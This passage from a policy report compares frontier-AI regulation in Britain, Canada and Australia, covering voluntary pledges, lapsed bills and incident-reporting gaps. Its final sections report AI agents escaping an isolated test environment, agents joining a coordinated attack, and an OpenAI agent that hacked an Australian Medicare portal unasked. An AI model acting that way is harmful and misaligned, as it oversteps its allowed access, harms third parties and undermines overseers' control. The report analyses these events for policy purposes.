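After those disclosures, Reuters asked Narayan about regulation. He said that the government would look at it if "it feels like regulation might be a way that helps us", as quoted in ITPro's *Reports*, and that he did not want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism". IBTimes UK called his comments among the clearest signs yet that ministers might legislate. But he set no standard for the labs to meet and no date for judging whether they had met it, so a lab reading the interview would not have known what to change. The government had promised this law without conditions two years earlier, so a conditional offer to consider one was a retreat.

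Other parliamentarians wanted much stronger measures. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that would ban artificial superintelligence, and members of the House of Lords proposed emergency powers to shut down AI systems and data centres. The government rejected the shutdown powers. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop people developing or misusing systems elsewhere (Mondaq, 2026). This is a reasonable objection to shutdown powers, but it does not apply to requiring test results, which a lab can send from anywhere.

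Narayan sounded firmer in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, according to Tech.eu. But he still only asked the labs to listen to their scientists, investigate unexpected behaviour and not release a system whose risks they could not control.

Narayan also raised Britain's dependence on technology from abroad. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* quotes him as saying that if the British state could not exercise "meaningful control" over the technologies the country depends on, neither could its people. He used this dependence as a reason for wanting more power over the labs, although it is supposed to make governments cautious about provoking them. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records, however, that in June MPs had voted by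 255 to 77 against making the government publish a strategy on risks including reliance on foreign technologies.

The speech's new legal proposal was to use the cyber bill, then before the House of Lords, to deal with AI incidents. Ministers would consider how people could identify and report serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how AI and data affect society, objected that the plan contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She said that even incident reporting was only under consideration and might apply only to the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services. The government's press release supports her account. According to the summary in *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, ministers would "explore" strengthening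 the bill and "look at" near misses, and would work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and operators.

### The cyber bill and its AI clause

One week after the speech the government did table an amendment, which partly answered Polo's objection. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. (Secondary legislation means detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an Act.)

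Commentators disagreed about how far the clause would reach. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refused. She reasoned that if an electricity company built something on an American model, the bill could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier to an essential service. On this reading, Britain could bind foreign labs without passing an AI bill.

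Miller, in *Cyber security*, read the clause much more narrowly. He said it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, while near misses would be "reported voluntarily, if at all". He runs the technology side of a company that sells AI security, so he has a commercial interest in stricter monitoring. But he also reported that when the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked in the Commons for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her.

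The two readings are compatible if ministers wrote a broad power but intend only a narrow use for now. Even on Smith's reading, the amendment would not by itself have required a lab to send anyone a test report in December 2026. A later minister would have to decide which developers to cover, what to ask them for and what to do if they refused. Until then the clause can't rate above level three on the scale, though it could support a rule at level four or five.

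Ministers had also left themselves little time to explain the AI amendment. The bill had its second reading in the Commons in January 2026, and the government carried it over to a new session in May, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). MPs finished their main work on the bill on 16 June, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), four months before the amendment existed. They therefore first debated the amendment when the bill came back from the Lords, on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill was still not law at the start of December.

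The government was much firmer with the organisations that suffer cyber attacks. Under the cyber bill, essential services will have to report serious attacks within 24 hours or face tougher penalties. In December the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* added a plan to make medium and large businesses report ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment for it. Ministers were therefore prepared to impose mandatory reporting on thousands of organisations in Britain while they were still considering it for a few labs abroad. Practical difficulty may explain some of the difference, since regulators already supervise hospitals and power companies, but it does not explain why ministers failed to publish even a draft duty for the labs, several of which have offices in London.

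### What Britain sought from other governments

Ministers proposed common international rules without having enacted a duty in Britain. Around the start of December, Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, told a committee of senior MPs that he wanted Britain's G20 presidency to produce a global agreement, a "Manchester Compact". ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* describes the four principles he wants governments to adopt. Among other things, developers should be open about what they know and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks.

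British law did not require frontier labs to do any of this. The proposal is consistent with a government that would bind the labs only if other governments did too, but it is equally consistent with one that preferred talking about rules to making them. In the plans ITPro reports, Burnham, like the leaders who signed the September call, did not offer to write the agreed principles into his own country's law.

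On 12 November 2026 Narayan and his Norwegian counterpart signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), under which AISI and its partner body AI Norway will exchange testing methods and knowledge about the risks of advanced systems. The ministers also agreed to explore working together on computing infrastructure and defence. They made no request of developers and specified that the statement creates no rights or obligations. Britain's refusal to sign the September call, which Norway had helped to launch, evidently did not prevent practical cooperation. The exchange could help the Norwegian government interpret a lab's results, but it gives Norway no right to obtain them.

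### Whether a law would have produced less

British ministers can argue that goodwill has brought AISI more than compulsion would. Labs have given it unreleased models, and AISI has tested some with safeguards switched off. A lab under legal orders might send lawyers to every meeting and hand over the minimum. Parliament would also struggle to write the right tests into law, because a test set in one session could be too easy by the next. By AISI's measurements, the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it was doubling in under five.

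These are good arguments against a badly written law, but they have little force against the one Kyle described in 2024, which would have made the existing agreements binding. Such a law could have given AISI a right of access and left its researchers to choose the tests. It might have made labs less willing to share anything the agreements didn't cover. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell in the EU, where the AI Act already binds them, and they kept giving models to AISI. A defender could fairly reply that the labs were choosing to help a government that had not legislated, though the defence then rests on a guess about how they would have reacted to a UK law.

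Ministers might also fear that labs would release models late in Britain, or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. She blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no law on frontier models, so other causes, such as data protection rules or the companies' own commercial plans, must account for its 7 per cent. If the same causes operate in the EU, the AI Act can account for at most about four percentage points of the EU figure. A law as narrow as Kyle's would presumably have affected a smaller share of releases than that.

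A company may cooperate voluntarily with a regulator that can also punish it, as Meta did in the UK. When Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, there in November 2026, it agreed to let the Information Commissioner's Office monitor the product and to report to the office as the product develops, according to The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). The office enforces data protection law and can fine companies that break it, which gave Meta a reason to cooperate that no lab has when AISI asks for a model. The case concerned a consumer product's use of personal data, so it is weak evidence about tests for weapons or hacking.

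AISI had no right of access to new models, and its goodwill with the labs was not enough to guarantee access in the autumn of 2026, after Washington asked developers to withhold new models from it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that by 12 October AISI was testing frontier models again, including Gemini 4 Argon. Even though Google DeepMind is based in London, AISI resumed testing only after the British government had negotiated with the American authorities as well as the developers.

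A British law would have been only a partial remedy. It would have helped if a lab had simply lost interest in cooperating, because the lab would have had to share its model or break the law. But if the American government forbids a lab to share a model and Britain forbids the lab to sell it without sharing it, the lab will probably stop selling it in Britain. In that case, a lab could more easily comply with a duty to submit a written test report, since a report reveals much less than the model does, although the American government could restrict reports too.

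## Canada: a lapsed bill and a voluntary code

Canada's government introduced an AI bill, whereas Britain's promised a law on frontier developers but never introduced it. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was one of three acts in Bill C-27, which the Canadian government introduced in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The other two would have rewritten the privacy law for companies and created a tribunal to hear privacy cases. Members of Parliament were still examining the bill in committee when the session ended in January 2025, so it lapsed.

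The bill's first version covered "high-impact" AI systems and left ministers to decide later which systems those were. David Lametti, then justice minister and now Canada's ambassador to the UN, describes it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026) as "edging more towards the European model". In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the committee amendments that would have extended the bill to general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. The committee never finished its work, so the amendments were never adopted.

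### What the bill would have required of a foreign lab

Champagne's ministry published the amendments with explanatory notes (ISED, 2023). They applied to AI systems offered "in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce", which covers a lab in San Francisco that sells subscriptions in Toronto. They set no computing threshold, so Cohere would have had the same basic duties as OpenAI. An American company would have had little reason to complain that Ottawa had singled it out, though a small Canadian developer might have objected to the paperwork.

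Before first offering a general-purpose system in Canada, a company would have had to assess the harm that foreseeable uses might cause, take measures to reduce it and test whether those measures worked. It would also have had to write a plain-language description of the system's capabilities, limitations and risks, and publish it if the system was open to the public. A qualified third party would then have checked that the company had done all this, a requirement that went further than the EU's AI Act.

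The third party would have checked compliance, not repeated the tests. Those tests covered safeguards, and the bill did not require anyone to look for particular dangerous abilities. The bill's marked-up text in Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023) defines harm as injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual. A nerve agent attack would have met that definition, but a developer could have disputed whether it was a "reasonably foreseeable" use of a chatbot.

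The rules on incidents were stricter. If a system had caused serious harm, or its safeguards had proved ineffective against such harm, whoever ran it would have had to stop it, fix it and report to a new AI and Data Commissioner. ISED explained in its notes on identical wording elsewhere in the bill that this included near misses, in which only luck or outside intervention had prevented serious harm. Three years later, Singapore's prime minister proposed that countries voluntarily share reports of this kind.

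With reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, the Commissioner could have ordered an audit, entered premises, copied data, tested the model and demanded confidential business information. The minister could have ordered a company to withdraw a system that could not be made compliant. According to Gowling WLG's *What is AIDA?*, penalties would have been up to 3 per cent of global revenue for breaches of the act and up to 5 per cent for the most serious offences, for which individuals could also have been imprisoned.

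As written, this was a level-five demand, but it would not have worked as one for some time, because most of the duties depended on regulations that ministers had yet to write, including the rules on who could serve as the third-party assessor. The Commissioner would also have sat inside ISED, the ministry that promotes the AI industry. Critics had called that a conflict of interest, and the amendments only partly addressed their objection, giving the Commissioner the investigative powers but leaving the minister the power to issue orders.

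### How the bill died

MPs approved the bill in principle by 205 votes to 109 in April 2023. The official record, Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), lists 34 subsequent committee meetings on it, the last on 26 September 2024. On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister, and the governor general prorogued Parliament at his request. Prorogation ends a session, and any government bill that has not passed lapses.

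Trudeau ended the session for reasons unrelated to AI policy, but the bill was already in trouble. It had gone more than three months without a committee meeting, it still had to pass two more stages in the Commons and every stage in the Senate, and an election was due by October.

The delay had domestic causes. The Council on Foreign Relations article mentions complaints that the bill was vague and that the government had drafted it without consulting the public. Champagne told the committee that people most consistently wanted more clarity. The Citizen Lab, a digital rights research group at the University of Toronto, suggested in a report that the government consider withdrawing the bill. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning research institute, blames an industry-dominated consultation that left out workers and civil society. The government had also tied its AI rules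 to a contested privacy law, much as British ministers later tied theirs to copyright.

In his letter to the committee, Champagne argued that failing to pass AIDA would leave AI unregulated for many years and make Canada less attractive to investors, because companies would not know which rules to expect. Although he had an interest in defending his own bill, his argument shows that a government can want both investment and a binding law. Whether the hope of investment leads to soft rules depends on what ministers believe investors want.

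### The voluntary code

Champagne launched a voluntary code for generative AI on 27 September 2023, the day after he appeared before the committee to discuss the bill. The code took effect immediately, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023), so it could apply while Parliament worked on the law.

The code's commitments are similar to the bill's requirements on several points. In the text published by ISED (2023), developers of publicly available systems promise to obtain third-party audits before release, conduct adversarial testing, publish information about capabilities, limitations and training data, and keep a database of incidents. The code and the bill differ mainly in what the government would learn and what it could do if a developer refused to comply.

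| Subject | AIDA with the 2023 amendments | Voluntary code |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and limitations | Company must publish a description | Company promises to publish information |
| Outside check before release | Third party assesses compliance | Third-party audit |
| Serious incidents | Report to the Commissioner | Company keeps its own database |
| Government access to records and models | Yes, in an audit | None |
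| Penalty | Up to 3 per cent of global revenue, or 5 per cent for the gravest offences | None |
| Leading American labs | Covered if they sell in Canada | None signed |

The code's opening sentence gives ChatGPT, DALL·E 2 and Midjourney as examples of the systems that had made it necessary, but ISED's list of 46 signatories includes neither OpenAI, which makes the first two, nor the company Midjourney. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft are also missing. Cohere signed, as did IBM, Intel and Salesforce, which are large American companies but not frontier developers.

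Many of the others use AI or represent people who do. They include a bank, a payments network, a charity for blind people and Quebec's regulator of real estate brokers. The Government of Canada's *Even more organizations adopting Canada’s voluntary code of conduct on artificial intelligence* (2024) presented ten new signatories as progress, and six more followed, according to the National Law Review's *Canada announces refreshed advisory council*. None of these additions was a company training the most capable models.

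The code was a level-two pledge for its signatories, but only a general appeal, at level one, for the leading labs, which refused to sign. The largest of these labs signed the Seoul commitments eight months later, so they were not opposed to pledges as such. They may have preferred one international promise to a different one for every country, or disliked the promise of audits before release. They faced no consequences for refusing the Canadian code.

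Canada began relying on voluntary promises well before President Trump returned to office. But until January 2025, it also had a pending bill that would have imposed penalties. The voluntary code became Canada's entire policy on general-purpose models only because the government chose not to replace the bill after it lapsed.

### The choice not to revive it

After the Liberals won the April 2025 election, Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon, a former journalist, as Canada's first AI minister. In a speech that June, Solomon said the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on getting economic benefits from AI. He said that neither the United States nor China showed any wish to accept constraints, and that Canada would gain little by acting alone. He still wanted to protect people's data and privacy.

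His remark about acting alone is a reason to seek partners or to pass a modest law that other countries could copy, but a weak reason to have no law. The EU's duties on general-purpose models were due to apply from August 2025. Canada could have avoided acting alone by copying them, and the labs would already have been preparing most of the documents.

On 15 June 2026 Solomon introduced Bill C-36, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), which lawyers at Fasken described as the third attempt at reforming privacy law for the private sector. Prorogation had ended both the privacy and AI parts of C-27 at once, but the government brought back only the privacy part. If lost parliamentary time had been the main problem, the government could have revived both, or at least promised to.

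Canada opened its own AI Safety Institute in November 2024, two months before the bill died. It therefore had people who could interpret a lab's test results when its demands became weaker, so a lack of expertise does not explain the decision.

The change of mind came after Trump returned to office, as the American-alignment explanation predicts. But it also came after a change of prime minister and of responsible minister, and Solomon's stated reasons were economic growth and the futility of acting alone. We cannot tell from the timing alone which of these explains the change, so it helps to look at a case where American pressure on Ottawa was explicit.

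### What the digital services tax taught Ottawa

In 2024 Canada enacted a 3 per cent tax, backdated to 2022, on the revenue large technology companies earned from Canadian users. American firms would have paid most of it, and the Biden administration objected formally that August. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax and threatened new tariffs. Two days later the Canadian government announced that it would withdraw the tax, and the talks resumed.

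Ottawa kept the tax through almost a year of complaints under two presidents, but gave way within two days once the whole trading relationship was at stake. Any minister planning a rule aimed at American technology companies would have noticed. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives cites a study of 260 complaints that ten American technology lobby groups made to US trade negotiators about laws in more than 40 countries. Canada was among the main targets.

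The episode does not show that Ottawa gave up AIDA for the same reason, because the bill had been dead for almost six months and Solomon had already announced the lighter approach when Trump broke off the talks. A tax also takes money from a company every year, while a disclosure duty mostly requires it to hand over documents it already has. The most common complaints in that study were about restrictions on moving data across borders, followed by digital services taxes and rules on cloud services. A law requiring test reports might have provoked less anger than the tax, but the tax's withdrawal gave ministers a reason not to try one.

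The concession did not bring a lasting end to the trade war either. The Council on Foreign Relations article still described it as "ongoing" in November 2026. That weakens the case for appeasing Washington, but it also means Ottawa had more to lose from opening another dispute.

### OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June for violent content, and had considered alerting the police but decided the case did not meet its threshold. Solomon summoned the company's safety staff to Ottawa to explain how it made such decisions. Within days OpenAI promised to change its criteria for referring cases to the police and to set up a direct line of contact with them.

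So the government got OpenAI to change its policy without a statute, and faster than Parliament could have passed one. Public anger and worldwide press coverage helped, but the government could not count on either in a less shocking case. It obtained a promise about police referrals, which is at level two on the scale. OpenAI still decided which conversations met the new criteria, and the government had no legal power to check.

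AIDA might not have prevented the failure. When OpenAI banned the account, nobody had yet been hurt, and the company could have said that its safeguards had worked. After the shooting, the bill's incident rules would probably have required OpenAI to assess whether the use of ChatGPT had contributed, directly or indirectly, and to report to the Commissioner if it had. The Commissioner could then have demanded the records if there were grounds to suspect a breach, whereas Solomon, without the law, could only ask for an explanation.

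On 10 June 2026 the government introduced a bill to make social media services and AI chatbots safer for children. The timing suggests that the shooting may have added urgency, but ministers had been working on online safety for years, and nothing in the bill's stated purpose ties it to Tumbler Ridge. Protecting children is also a very different aim from testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. At the end of July Canada still had no provision on reporting serious AI incidents.

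### The 2026 strategy

Carney presented a national strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. He openly acknowledged Canada's dependence, saying that foreign companies could use AI products to shape Canadian lives while Canada "lacks the leverage to push back" (AP, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used*, 2026). He proposed building Canadian computing power, supporting Canadian companies and joining with other democracies to pool research, computing and procurement.

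The strategy also promised new privacy and online safety laws and an expanded AI Safety Institute (Aydogan, 2026, *Canada launches 'AI for All Strategy' to boost sovereignty, create jobs*). The institute would get $50 million to monitor risks and evaluate AI systems, and a new certificate would identify products that met federal standards (Western Standard, *Federal government launches national AI strategy*). None of the measures these accounts describe would oblige a frontier lab to submit a model or a test report, so a lab could decline if the institute offered to test its model.

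Two weeks later, officials and policy advisers met at the British High Commission in Ottawa under a rule that let journalists report what people said without naming them. One adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, and concluded that Canada needed a coalition of middle powers, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The adviser is surely right that a call for a pause would fail, since a pause would cost the labs billions. But that doesn't mean nothing would happen if Canada asked the labs for test results as a condition of selling there. Another speaker, just back from California, said staff at several American labs wanted middle powers to do more.

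Speaking at Chatham House in London in October, Solomon called for a coalition of like-minded countries to build and govern technology together, according to the institute's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Canada had already signed the September call, and it signed the Paris Call in November. These actions are consistent with a government that would prefer common rules to national ones. But Canada had let its own bill lapse, so it had little to offer as a model.

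### Owning a developer

On 29 October Carney announced that the government would invest up to $1.6 billion (Canadian) in Cohere. "We are not waiting for the future of AI to be decided somewhere else," he said (Global News, *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*). In return, Cohere promised to keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs, invest at least $1.7 billion in computing infrastructure by 2030 and continue working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

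Solomon said the stake gave Canadians "a seat at the table to control and build this technology", as quoted in BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake*. That may be true at Cohere, where the money comes in stages tied to milestones, which gives the government a way to hold the company to its promises. But Canadians cannot check how firm those promises are, because Solomon has defended keeping the detailed terms confidential (BetaKit's *Q&A* (2026)). The stake also gives Ottawa no information about whether OpenAI or Anthropic has a dangerous model.

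The investment also changes the government's interests, because a law like AIDA would now impose costs on a company in which the state owns shares. As industry minister, Champagne told MPs that they must pass AIDA without delay. He is now finance minister, and in November he called Cohere "a poster child" for state investment (BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* (2026)). A computing threshold like California's might exempt Cohere, but the law would then look more protectionist.

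Lametti presents this as a deliberate choice. Instead of passing one law for the whole economy, Canada would build its own capacity, legislate against specific harms and form coalitions issue by issue. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Canada did not "want to be reliant on hyperscalers that are south of the border", meaning the American companies that own most of the world's large data centres. AIDA's breadth was one reason it stalled, which is a good argument for targeted laws. But a short law requiring frontier developers to file test reports and notify the government of incidents would also have been targeted, and Lametti's argument does not explain why Canada lacks one.

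Domestic capacity will also take a long time to replace what Canadians buy from abroad. Meta has committed C$13 billion to one data centre in Alberta, several times what the government is putting into Cohere. The investment gives Ottawa another reason to stay on good terms with American companies, though nobody has produced evidence that it influenced Canada's AI rules.

### Access or regulation

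Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued in July 2026 that Canada should seek assured access to AI models in its trade talks. The American government's order to Anthropic a month earlier had shown how quickly foreigners could lose access to the best models. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* had made a similar case in February, arguing that guaranteed access was necessary to benefit economically from AI and to protect against cyberattacks. On this view, a right to see a lab's test results does little for a country that cannot use the model.

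The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, by contrast, wants Canada and its partners to use trade talks to make market access and AI partnerships conditional on binding standards. It also wants them to apply their existing consumer, competition and procurement laws, and cites a poll in which 85 per cent of Canadians wanted AI regulated. Its plan depends on countries coordinating, and it concedes that no middle power can shift AI governance alone.

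A treaty could guarantee access and leave each country free to require safety reports, but the two aims would compete in a negotiation. The European Council on Foreign Relations notes that the United States has used its technological lead to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. Canada could expect similar demands if it made access its main request, and might have to promise not to regulate the labs in order to buy from them.

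Canada could also make that concession and gain little. Trade agreements usually let a government set aside its obligations for national security reasons, and Washington cited national security for the June order, according to AFP's report in Boursorama's *IA* (2026). An ordinary access clause would therefore probably not have stopped the order. A Canadian disclosure law would not have stopped it either, but it would at least have given Ottawa information about the models Canadians could still use.

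## Australia: mandatory guardrails proposed and dropped

In January 2024 the Australian government concluded that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough to prevent harm. That September the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten "mandatory guardrails" in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) and asked the public what kind of law should impose them. The government modelled much of its plan for AI regulation on Canada's AIDA, a bill that lapsed four months later.

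Ed Husic, then industry minister, promised to act "as soon as we can", according to TechRepublic's *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI*. The consultation closed on 4 October, and the government had published 275 submissions by the middle of the month (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024, *Taking responsibility*). In the meantime, companies could follow a voluntary standard similar to the proposed guardrails, which the department described as practice for the law to come.

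### What the guardrails would have required of a foreign lab

The guardrails would have covered AI in high-risk settings, such as software that decides who gets a job, and every general-purpose model. The department reasoned that because people can use such a model in unforeseen ways, its intended use is a poor guide to its risk. It set no computing threshold, although it asked whether a shorter list of duties would be enough for some models. It also acknowledged that most of the highly capable models came from abroad, and wanted Australian rules to match those of other jurisdictions to keep compliance costs low.

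A lab in San Francisco would have had to test its model before release, including with adversarial tests for dangerous capabilities. It would have had to explain the model's capabilities, limitations and risks to businesses building on it, and keep its test methods and results available to the authorities. It would also have needed a conformity assessment to check that it had met the guardrails before it put the model on the market. The department left open whether the lab, an outside assessor or a public body would do the assessment.

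The most unusual duty would have required any organisation training a state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities to disclose the training run to the Australian government. Officials would have known about the model well before anyone could buy it.

The proposal was much weaker on incidents. Businesses using a model would have had to report serious failures to its developer, but nobody would have had to tell the government. The department mentioned the EU's duty to report serious incidents to an authority but did not propose a similar one.

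There was also some confusion about whether the duties applied to models or systems. The department distinguished a model from the finished product built around it, which it called a system, but in one passage it described general-purpose models as "AI systems". The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Submissions Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* quoted that passage and asked for clarity. The distinction matters because a duty on the model falls on a developer such as OpenAI, while a duty on the system may fall on the bank that uses it.

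The department set out three legal routes, which differed greatly in how well they could reach a foreign lab.

| Legal route | How it would work | Reach over a foreign developer |
|---|---|---|
| Amend existing laws | Each regulator adds guardrails to the laws it already enforces | Only where those laws already cover developers |
| Framework law | One act defines the guardrails and other laws put them into effect | Limited in the same way |
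| New AI act | One act creates the duties, with an independent regulator to enforce them | Full |

Only a new AI act would have reliably bound the leading labs. The department did not say what the penalties would be, so the proposal could have been level four or five on the five-level scale.

### Existing law instead

On 2 December 2025 the government released a National AI Plan without the guardrails. In a joint statement, the industry minister, Tim Ayres, and his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, said established laws would remain the "foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks" (MLex, *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms*, 2025). *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, by the law firm MinterEllison, said that there would be no standalone AI act and that Australia would not make the guardrails mandatory, though some coverage described them as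 paused. Another law firm, Maddocks, noted that the plan allowed for new laws if particular risks emerged.

Fifteen months earlier, the department had said the existing regulatory system was unfit for the distinct risks of AI. It had also found that many Australian laws place obligations on businesses that use AI rather than on the companies that develop it, a gap the plan did not close.

Ministers did promise an AI Safety Institute, like Britain's AISI, to monitor and test models and share the findings. They gave it A$29.9 million, less than a quarter of AISI's budget for a single year. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, found that the Australian institute was still recruiting staff in March 2026. Region (2026) reported that by then the government had also scrapped a promised advisory body of AI experts, after spending almost A$200,000 searching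 for members.

The government also made agreements with individual companies. Anthropic signed a memorandum around the start of April 2026, agreeing to share findings about its models' capabilities and risks with the institute and to take part in joint evaluations. This level-three arrangement committed no other lab. On 23 April the government signed a memorandum with Microsoft "on collaboration on AI opportunities". The Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026) mentions it in a briefing on the use of AI in the public service, which suggests that safety testing was not the memorandum's main subject.

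A shortage of qualified assessors may have contributed to the government's decision to drop the guardrails. The department had noted in 2024 that who carried out conformity assessments might initially depend on how many organisations had the expertise. But such a shortage would not have prevented the government from requiring labs to submit their own results.

### Whether the hope of investment decided it

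The plan's timing and contents fit the investment explanation. Bird & Bird's *A New Era for AI Governance in Australia* explains that the plan aimed to attract investment in computing power and data centres, and MinterEllison thought its light touch was "seemingly designed to accelerate investment and innovation". The same minister was responsible for attracting technology companies and regulating them. Within days of the plan's release, OpenAI and the Australian company NextDC announced an A$7 billion data-centre project in Sydney.

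But Amazon had announced A$20 billion of spending on Australian data centres in June 2025, while the government was still considering the guardrails. Either the proposal did not worry Amazon much, or the company had guessed that ministers would abandon it. In both cases the government had less reason to think it had to drop the guardrails to get the money.

The government also refused OpenAI and Anthropic exemptions from copyright law, which they probably wanted more than an end to the guardrails. The exemptions would have let them train models on Australian works without permission. Canberra told them to negotiate licences instead, which caused friction with both companies, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Licences could cost a lab a great deal every year, whereas labs already ran most of the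 tests in the guardrails. If ministers had put pleasing the labs above everything else, they would have given way on copyright as well. They may still have dropped the guardrails to please the labs, choosing the concession that would meet the least opposition at home. Australian writers and musicians fought hard over copyright, and the guardrails had no lobby of that size.

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, also recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had looked for gaps in existing law. It regarded rules specific to AI as a last resort and estimated that AI could add about A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. Most of that gain would come from Australian businesses using AI, so a minister could accept the argument without wanting new data centres. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release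 of national plan*, wrote that the government had "given business what it wants". Those businesses included many Australian firms that would have had to comply with the rules on high-risk uses.

Most of the foreign laws Australia had hoped to match were also gone. The duty to disclose training runs followed President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, the month AIDA lapsed. Britain's promised bill had not appeared. Of the main models the department had cited, only the EU's AI Act remained in force. An Australian minister who wanted rules in line with those of other English-speaking countries had none left to follow. The lack of such models may have mattered as much as any investment, though Australia could still have copied the EU.

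### The Medicare incident

The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened while the companies were testing their agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and then reached Hugging Face (Wilkinolls, 2026). METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

On 11 August, Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, responded to one such incident by recommending that users restrict agents to low-risk tasks and keep a human watching over them (ASD, 2026). This advice is sensible, but it could not have protected anyone from an agent that somebody else was running.

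Early on 19 June in Canberra (still 18 June in California), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Nobody had asked it to hack anything. By the next day, OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion internally. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister later tabled in parliament.

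OpenAI says it learned of the intrusion only in August, when it reviewed billions of agent runs. It waited about four more weeks before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, using an address where the public can report security flaws. OpenAI explained that its model could run commands on the server without a password, and had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. The company had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records or personal information.

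The government also lost time. Services Australia noticed the email about a day and a half later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and took nine days in all to inform the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute. Officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of an Australian news report.

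On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal controls on the company's agents (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

### What OpenAI had to report

Australian law contained several duties to report cyber incidents, but they applied to organisations that suffer them.

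| Law | Who must report | Why it did not require OpenAI to tell Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act | An organisation holding personal information, if a breach is likely to cause serious harm | Services Australia held the data, and OpenAI found no sign of access to personal information |
| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Operators of critical infrastructure | OpenAI did not operate the portal |
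| Cyber Security Act 2024 | Businesses that pay a ransom | Nobody paid one |
| EU AI Act and California's SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models, for certain serious incidents | Reports go to authorities in the EU and California |

The Standard reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the committee that they had discretion over whether to notify. In Schwab and colleagues' terms for incident reporting, Australia had no named recipient, no event that triggered a duty to report, no deadline and no consequence for failing to report. OpenAI therefore decided whom to tell and when, and it sent its notification to a public inbox.

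Neither the dropped guardrails nor pre-release access like Britain's would have closed this gap. The guardrails might have applied to OpenAI's internal use of its agent, since the department counted internal use as deployment. But they would have required the deployer to report failures to the developer, and OpenAI was both, so it would have been reporting to itself.

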